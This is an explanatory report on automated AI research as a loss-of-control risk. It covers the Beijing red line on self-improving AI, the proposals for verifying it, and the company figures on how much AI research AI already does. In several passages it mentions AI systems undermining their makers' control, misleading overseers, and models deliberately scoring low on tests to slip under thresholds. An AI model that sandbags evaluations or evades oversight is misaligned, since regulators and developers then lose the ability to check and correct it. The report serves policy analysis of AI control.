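# Automated AI research as a loss-of-control risk and a strategic prize

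## What automated AI research is and why it is both feared and wanted

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, code, run and judge the experiments that improve AI, with little or no human labour. The leading AI companies already give part of this work to their own systems and intend to give them more. Many AI scientists want governments to limit the practice, because people could lose control of the systems it produces. Some strategists, who often have the same future in mind, want their own country to automate AI research first, because they expect the winner to hold a lasting lead over every rival.

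### I. J. Good's argument

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

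Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote this passage tend to cut its final clause, where Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not assume that people would work out how to control it themselves. His paper was still hopeful, and opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

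Good's process is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next one. One possible outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which the loop speeds up by itself and capabilities rise very fast. Such an explosion could end in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

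Good's reasoning is sound, but it leaves open how long each improvement takes. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes twelve months. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, the second takes six months and the third three, and any number of doublings fits inside two years. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the one before, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven. Progress then keeps slowing and there is no explosion, even though each machine designs a better one. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call the accelerating pattern hyperbolic growth. They expect friction to flatten any such curve well before it reaches infinity, and say that nobody knows where the flattening would start. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the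 twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* page).

### One round of the loop

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's answers are good. A researcher at an AI company might suspect that a different selection of training text would let a model learn as much with less computing.

Research starts with choosing which hunch to pursue, and people still do most of that choosing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. It separates the scientist's tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments deserve computing power, from the engineer's tasks of building and running those experiments. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe the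 same division inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it remains well behind them in choosing goals. People are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

The next step is writing the code. At the leading companies, AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer through many steps of a task, now write much of it while a person directs and reviews. Review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where agents produce code faster than staff can read it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If coding and running experiments took up 80% of research time and AI cut that to nothing, the other 20% would take as long as before, so research would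 go only five times faster.

The agents then run the experiment, training several small models on the new selection of text, watching for crashes and restarting what fails. The scarce input at this stage is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. An agent may write a hundred variants of an experiment in the time a person needs for one, but every variant needs chips to run on. Genewein and colleagues point out that even automated researchers must wait for their experiments to finish, and the experiments keep getting larger.

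The company then tests the small models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and compares the scores with those of models trained the old way. AI does some of the marking here too. If the tests can't separate real improvements from flukes, later rounds of research will build on the flukes. Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most likely practical barriers to the loop, because self-improvement could stall or degenerate if reliable feedback does not grow as fast as the number of results.

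If the new selection of text holds up, the company uses it in the large training run that makes its next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this process as a chain in which a failure at any link can delay the rest, and adds that people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. The company then uses the finished model internally, often before releasing it to the public, so the next round starts with a more capable model.

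Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist who works on game theory, describes a toy version of automated AI research in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so after a single prompt with no real detail on how to proceed. When asked to improve the model, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The model was still poor, which Conitzer attributes to how little compute an ordinary user gets. The experiment shows that today's systems can carry out many of the steps of AI research unaided, but it is no evidence that they can find the ideas that would make a successor better than themselves.

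It is unclear how much the loop could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", their measure of combined hardware and software progress, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Automated research most directly affects the algorithms. Hardware and spending also depend on chip factories, power stations and investors, which an AI system cannot speed up at will.

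### Degrees of automation

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, splits the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far each has been automated. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. In the middle of the scale, AI speeds up parts of the task or does large chunks of it while a person makes the decisions. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves.

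The same grades apply loosely to the whole loop. When AI only assists, human researchers still do the research, with better tools. Automated AI research begins when AI does most of the work and people approve it. In a closed loop, AI systems choose the problems, run the experiments and train their successor without people. Current practice is somewhere between assistance and supervised work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now finish nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

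The line between supervised work and a closed loop is blurry. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable, and its members soon found that they meant different things by the term. It was unclear, for example, whether a process counts if people only supply more hardware or only approve each step. Conitzer worries that approval can become a formality. A judge deciding on bail may rarely overrule a program that labels the defendant "high-risk", even though the program is simple and the judge knows the field. A person who must approve a superhuman system's case for building an even more capable one is in a much weaker position. This problem affects the best-known proposed limit, which scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 framed in terms of human approval.

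The word "self" also causes confusion, because in this loop one model helps to make another, and no step requires a program to rewrite its own code while it runs. Genewein and colleagues use "self" only to mean that a process builds on its own results, and they describe several ways this can happen. AI can write better training code or design better chips. It can also produce training data, since proofs, software tools and worked solutions that took one model a great deal of computing can give the next model a more advanced starting point. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, with no change to its design. Groups of AI agents might also divide up their work, specialise and reinvest the effort they save, though today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel. A law against programs that edit their own code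 would cover almost none of these methods.

### Why people fear it

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Toner and colleagues describe two ways automated research could bring it closer. People would see less of the research, because AI systems would produce fewer results that a person can read and competition would leave less time to read them. Progress would also be faster, leaving researchers, executives and officials less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond.

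Today's models occasionally show misalignment, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Anthropic also warns that if these models build their successors, misalignment could become more common and harder to understand with each generation.

Loss of control does not require an AI that is hostile to people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express the problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do at a given time and C_control is the capacity of people and institutions to understand, restrain and interrupt them. Automated research would increase C_AI, while oversight would still be limited by how fast committees and inspectors can work. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that there is no agreed measure of either quantity, that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and that handing work to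 machines is not a permanent loss of control so long as people keep a realistic way to take it back.

The companies respond that automated AI research can also be used to improve safety. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could be an automated alignment researcher, although it concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Conitzer doubts that this avoids the problem. If people hand all further alignment work to an AI system, building that system is the last alignment work they do themselves, and they have to get it right without a clear picture of what comes afterwards.

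### What a limit would cost

A red line is a limit on AI behaviour or development that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. Some red lines require governments to give up little. For example, in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Heads of government want to make that decision themselves, and a state that secretly gave it to a machine would gain a little speed but run a greater risk of starting a war by mistake.

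A limit on automated AI research would forbid work that states expect to bring new weapons, stronger cyber forces and faster economic growth. Strategists who expect the most from this research think it could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. On this view, a state that keeps the limit while a rival breaks it risks domination by that rival as well as economic loss. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his paper should read "extinction". He gave international competition as the reason people could not stop the machines from taking over.

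An agreement to pause AI development would depend heavily on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are complying. Anthropic observes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many innocent uses, and that anyone who continued in secret while the others paused could take the lead. Inspectors have policed other complex technologies, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the methods and the trust behind them took decades to build. Some strategists would rather rely on threats to sabotage a rival's project, an idea known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

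The claim that a limit on automated AI research would deprive a state of its best chance of gaining power is a hypothesis. It holds only if AI systems can build successors that are better at AI research, if a lead in this process lasts, and if governments believe both.

Experts are split on whether the loop works. Some at the CSET workshop expected ever faster progress, others an early plateau, and others that people would keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the question, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When AI fails at a task, one observer may see a lasting barrier where another expects a breakthrough next year. Measurements so far also conflict. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan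 and colleagues note that Anthropic's own tests put its recent models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Both the danger and the strategic advantage depend on the loop working, so if it fizzles out, a limit would neither give up much advantage nor prevent much harm.

Whether a lead lasts depends on how fast rivals can copy or steal the result, and on whether skill at AI research carries over to other work. A system that excels at improving AI may still need years of data and trial and error before it can build a better missile or run a factory, and rivals could catch up in that time. In a September 2026 report on CSET's *CyberAI* page, Andrew Lohn argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee economic or military benefits unless a state knows how it will turn AI into profit or victory.

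Governments will act on what they expect from automated AI research, whether or not it ever produces runaway progress. A state that expects a decisive advantage will race for it and suspect its rivals of cheating. If a state expects no such advantage, it could readily agree to a limit but would see little reason to pay for inspections. Fist and colleagues advise the United States to prepare for both possibilities by tightening controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend its lead, while working with China on guidelines for rapid capability growth and ways to verify them.

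## The 2024 Beijing red line on self-improving AI and its successors

The best-known proposal for limiting automated AI research comes from a group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024. This was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where leading AI researchers and policy experts discuss how to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Participants at the first meeting, held near Oxford in October 2023, had already argued that developers should convince regulators that their systems will not cross red lines. Their statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Berkeley research centre CHAI.

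### Who met and what they signed

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI on 10 and 11 March. According to the hosts' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants spent the first day on technical and policy discussions and finished with a joint statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials, whom the release does not name, and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.ai. The hosts reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the conversation was private and did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

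The statement had 24 signatories, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. They included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed, though neither had previously expressed much concern about the risks of the most advanced AI. The statement contains no binding requirements, so their companies took on no obligations. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists no Beijing signatories affiliated with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

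The signatories proposed five red lines. Four would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, unduly increasing their own power, substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm. The fifth says that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines. Without this rule, a system could obtain human approval by misinforming the person who gives it.

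### What "explicit human approval and assistance" permits

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that "no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve of this and assist with it. The rule covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater abilities. Covering new systems is essential because AI now improves through each model helping to build the next.

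The Beijing clause begins with "no AI system", so its limit applies to a machine. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) separates limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave on their own, and the Beijing clause is the second kind. A company or government does not break it merely by deciding to automate its research. But improvement rarely comes from one machine. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as a joint property of AI and the research organisation around it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe loops that run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure. They argue that anyone who calls such a loop autonomous has to specify how much people contribute and where, but the Beijing clause specifies neither.

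The words "be able to" limit what an AI system could do, even if it never does it. Taken literally, they require that a system either lack the skill to build its equal or be prevented from using that skill. The skill is hard to remove, because a model that programs well and understands machine learning already has much of what it needs. In practice, the clause therefore requires barriers, such as withholding the passwords needed to start a large training run.

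The clause sets no minimum size for "improve", so a trivial gain counts as much as a large one. It also doesn't specify which human must approve, how often, or after what checks. "Assistance" means that people must help as well as consent, but the clause doesn't say how much, so supplying the electricity might count.

An AI system might rewrite part of its own training code so that the next version costs 5% less to train. If an engineer reads the change, tests it, approves it and starts the run, the clause permits this, and the engineer has real control. The clause would also permit the engineer to approve a hundred such changes a month, although together they could become the accelerating loop that the scientists feared. On a literal reading, a system crosses the line if it could start the run itself and waits only because it was told to, even if it always obeys.

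Suppose the changes become too long and unfamiliar for anyone at the company to follow, and staff approve them because earlier ones worked. A person would still have explicitly approved every change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a similar point about a definition of AI-"led" research that requires a person to approve the work but not to understand it. The paper also discusses the idea of a critical threshold of understanding, below which oversight becomes empty. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. That figure doesn't measure how well staff understood what they approved, and the Beijing clause would not require the company to find out.

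A state programme could go further if a minister signed an order approving every improvement that a national laboratory's AI systems make in the coming year, and provided the buildings, chips and power. Because this would count as explicit human approval and assistance, the systems could then run the whole loop by themselves without crossing the line. The scientists surely did not intend this, and a treaty could rule it out by requiring a separate decision for each training run. But the state that hopes to gain from the research would still make each decision, so its rivals would have little reason to feel safer.

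A state that accepts the loose reading gives up almost nothing. Under the strict reading, people must understand each improvement before they approve it, so research can go no faster than people can study the results, and the state loses the acceleration that makes automated research a strategic prize. The strict rule is also much harder to check. An inspector can look for a signature, or test whether an AI system can reach the training cluster unaided, but would struggle to establish whether the person who signed had understood the change.

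### Enforcement, from Beijing to Shanghai

The Beijing signatories proposed ways to enforce their red lines. They wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or ability. They also wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on whether an international audit found its rules adequate. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines, and could do so with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

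The statement also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Some signatories individually asked for less. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, favoured at least 10 or 15% in a discussion published later that month, according to AI Safety in China.

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcing the Beijing lines, according to the press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the lines. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model may be approaching a line. Models below the thresholds would need only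 limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. An international body would bring the national authorities together, and countries that ignored the common standards could lose access to markets.

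This would fix part of the Beijing clause, because a minister's blanket approval would no longer be enough and the developer would have to produce evidence about the system itself. However, a state laboratory would present that evidence to its own government. The scientists recognised this problem and called for research into ways for states to verify one another's claims, including audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They presented these as methods still to be developed.

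The threat of losing market access puts strong pressure on a company that sells abroad. It would do little to a military laboratory that sells nothing, or to a government that values a decisive strategic advantage above its exports. The Venice plan was also weakest before deployment, and a company can use a model for automated research long before releasing it. The scientists wanted a safety case before a developer deploys a model, but wrote only that states "could require" expert approval before further training.

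The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and dealt mainly with deception. Its participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also called for mandatory safety evaluations and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* notes that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their makers' control.

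By then, people close to the Chinese leadership were worried about AI self-improvement. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai days after the dialogue. According to Concordia AI, Zheng warned that once AI directs its own training, it could develop beyond people's ability to predict and control it. Zheng also expected that hurried deployment could give a country a temporary strategic advantage but reduce human oversight. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with a red line for uncontrolled autonomous AI research. An accompanying report covers tests of 18 models against the framework's red lines and early warning signs. An adviser's views and a laboratory's voluntary work do not show that Beijing would accept inspection.

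### A deadline and a threshold

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea from scientists to a much wider public. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people support it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. In the French text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the signatories urge governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement.

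The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. One of its examples is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit this to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but the wording differs from Beijing's. "Significantly" exempts minor tuning, which makes the rule more practical but adds a term to argue over. The wording also drops the requirement of human assistance, so a state could comply by authorising everything, without having to claim that people took part.

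Workshops since the launch have brought more agreement on which risks need red lines than on the specific lines, which diplomats would have to agree on. The campaign's organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, came up independently at each of its workshops. The 76 experts at the Athens Roundtable, held in London, covered seven areas, again including loss of control. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) cautions that the specific lines it lists had notable support but not full consensus.

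Three months before the deadline, civil society groups were still asking governments to open negotiations. On 24 September 2026, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society published the *Statement on RSI 2026*, which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Its signatories object that AI companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to use those limits as the starting point for one common threshold that independent parties verify.

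To support the threshold, they ask for an authority with power over developers, including over models used only inside a company. This would close the gap left at Venice. Auditors would choose the scope of their own tests and could publish the results. Governments would prepare an international response to serious incidents, with the means to shut systems down. The statement welcomes a call by more than 27 heads of state and government that week to keep AI under human control, and asks more countries to join it.

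The AI Safety Connect statement's call for independent verification improves on the Beijing clause, which a developer could satisfy by approving its own work. But the statement does not specify a value for the threshold, or even a quantity to measure. Four days after its release, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it, far fewer than had signed the Global Call.

In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, one of those organisations, urged countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States. In the meantime, he wanted governments to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had done.

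### Why researchers doubt that a precise line can track the danger

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked people who build or study such systems what they thought of red lines. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to a 40- to 60-minute interview in August or September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. They were asked how AI might automate AI research, what risks would follow, what anyone should do about those risks and, where relevant, about the Beijing clause.

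Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen said it would make other risks worse by speeding up the development of every dangerous ability at once. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

These figures do not show what AI researchers in general believe. Most of those invited did not take part, and Field and colleagues found some of those who did through personal contacts and recommendations. The lead author alone devised the categories for the answers, and an AI system helped sort the interviews into them. The study does give a detailed account of why people who take the danger seriously may still doubt the remedy. The interviewees were divided over red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that,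 if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

One objection is what the study calls the specification problem. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent. Suppose governments ban any model that scores above 80% on a test of machine-learning engineering. A developer could divide the work among three specialised models that each score 70%, or train a capable model to do badly on the test. Another model might score 85% but have no talent for choosing experiments, so banning it would prevent nothing. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" targets the danger more directly, but two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a laboratory had broken it.

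*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* offers a reason to expect this difficulty. It describes the loop with a reproduction number, R_AI, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. R_AI compares the further research progress that a small improvement produces with the rising difficulty of making progress. If R_AI were 0.8, an improvement worth 10 points would lead to another 8, then 6.4, and the total would approach 50. At 1.1, the same improvement would lead to another 11 points, then 12.1, and the gains would keep growing. On this account, the loop takes off when the whole research system passes a critical boundary, not when a model reaches a particular level of intelligence. The same model might then be safe in a laboratory with few chips and dangerous in one with many, and an inspector could not distinguish the two cases by testing the model alone.

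The interviewees also worried about verification and enforcement. A researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that getting people to prove their compliance would be "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance or authoritarian control. Another common worry was that the line would be drawn too early, which could block useful research, or too late to have any effect. One company researcher thought AI might pass any threshold set in the near term without much happening, which would make the rule look "pretty silly".

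Several sceptics preferred transparency and proposed that companies report how far they have automated their research and which models they use internally. Reporting on internal models matters because half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. A state would give up less by agreeing to reporting than to a ban, but reporting would not stop anyone from automating AI research, and a state that fears its rivals would still have to verify their reports.

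A year after the interviews, the definition was still unsettled. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports broad agreement that self-improving AI is a serious security risk but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. Its first essay, Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, addresses how to tell recursive self-improvement apart from routine AI development.

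### The case for agreeing on a rough line early

Supporters of red lines accept that the wording is unfinished. The Global Call's organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and expect scientists and diplomats to supply the details. They argue that waiting would leave fewer technical and political options while the risk of cross-border harm grows. If AI research does speed up, a government that waits for a perfect definition may still be negotiating when AI systems begin to improve themselves.

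The early-warning thresholds from Venice partly answer the specification problem, because a warning need not mark the exact point of danger if it reliably comes first. Drink-driving limits work the same way. Blood alcohol is a crude measure of how badly someone will drive, but police can test for it and stop many drivers before they crash. One former company researcher in the study by Field and colleagues saw the appeal of such crude rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

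Unlike a driver taking a breath test, an AI developer may be able to lower a test score without making the system any less dangerous. A limit on AI research would therefore have to rest on something that is hard to disguise. It would also have to be low enough to leave a margin for error, but a lower limit would stop more harmless research and require each state to give up more.

The campaign's organisers point to arms treaties that rivals signed during the Cold War, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. That treaty established a lasting norm against biological weapons, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 created a body to verify compliance, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

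A rough line on automated AI research is therefore more useful if it comes with a duty to report and a right to inspect, even while people dispute exactly where the line should be. Many of the sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed want reporting anyway, and the reports would give governments some of the evidence they need to draw a better line.

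## How much AI research AI already does, and what has gone wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish the kind of reports that many sceptics of red lines prefer, though each company decides what to measure. OpenAI wants the law to require all developers, including itself, to publish such reports.

### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published *The jagged frontier*, a study of how its researchers use coding agents. Its main measure is the share of delegated tasks that agents finish with no human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

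From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Part of the gap may be because a failing run is often easy to recognise, whereas serving code has to be both correct and fast.

To judge success in its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier assess the tasks that researchers gave to agents, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish. This probably left out much open-ended research, where it can take months to learn whether an idea was good. Even so, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, and warned that researchers may have changed what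 they delegate. Some of the rise could therefore come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. These figures are based on customer list prices, not OpenAI's own costs, and they also rise when researchers switch to more expensive models.

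What researchers would give up to keep the agents is a better guide to the agents' value. In a survey of 101 people, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents do the work of ten without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the agents' running time might suggest, which in October averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

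Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, they credited them to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which it says would also work under human supervision.

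### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

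Anthropic also gives every new model code that trains a small AI model, which it has to speed up as much as possible without breaking. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would not become 52 times faster. But the test does show that Claude now far surpasses skilled people at this kind of work, where the goal is fixed and a program can measure every attempt.

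To test its models' research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This sample favoured the models, because the researchers had all chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models could therefore help a researcher who has made a poor choice, but a researcher who always followed their advice would abandon many good ideas.

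A newer index covers all of Anthropic's research and development. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time, and Claude supplies some of the ratings. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate among tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

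Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move from reviewing code to choosing which experiments to run as automation spreads. Its staff already have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue.

### From finished tasks to faster progress

A higher success rate saves time only if checking the work is quick. Suppose an agent succeeds at a share *p* of tasks that would each take a person *t* hours, and checking each result takes a person *c* hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average saving is *pt* − *c* hours per task. For a three-hour task at October's 46% success rate, delegation saves time if checking takes less than about 83 minutes. At March's 23%, the limit was about 41 minutes, so the improvement makes many more tasks worth delegating.

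Success at single tasks is also a poor guide to success at whole projects. Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. If an agent had a 79% chance of completing each phase, and any failure ended the project, it would complete all six about 24% of the time, or about 1% of the time if the chance were 46%. These are not forecasts, since real agents can retry and people can step in, but they show why agents that finish half their tasks may be a long way from running the whole research process by themselves.

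The number of experiments is a similarly weak measure. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number in August, but the company also had more chips by then, and researchers may learn less from a thousand experiments on a poor idea than from one on a good idea. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cautioned in July that published cases of AI contributing to research are mostly successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

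A more direct way to measure speed is to look at the models the research produces, which METR tried at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated that since October 2025 the company's scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

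METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

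This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The index covers well-specified tasks, which are also the tasks AI systems do best in research. The evidence is less favourable for research that needs new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

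Nor would a doubling of speed amount to an intelligence explosion, because a single measurement cannot show whether the pace will keep rising.

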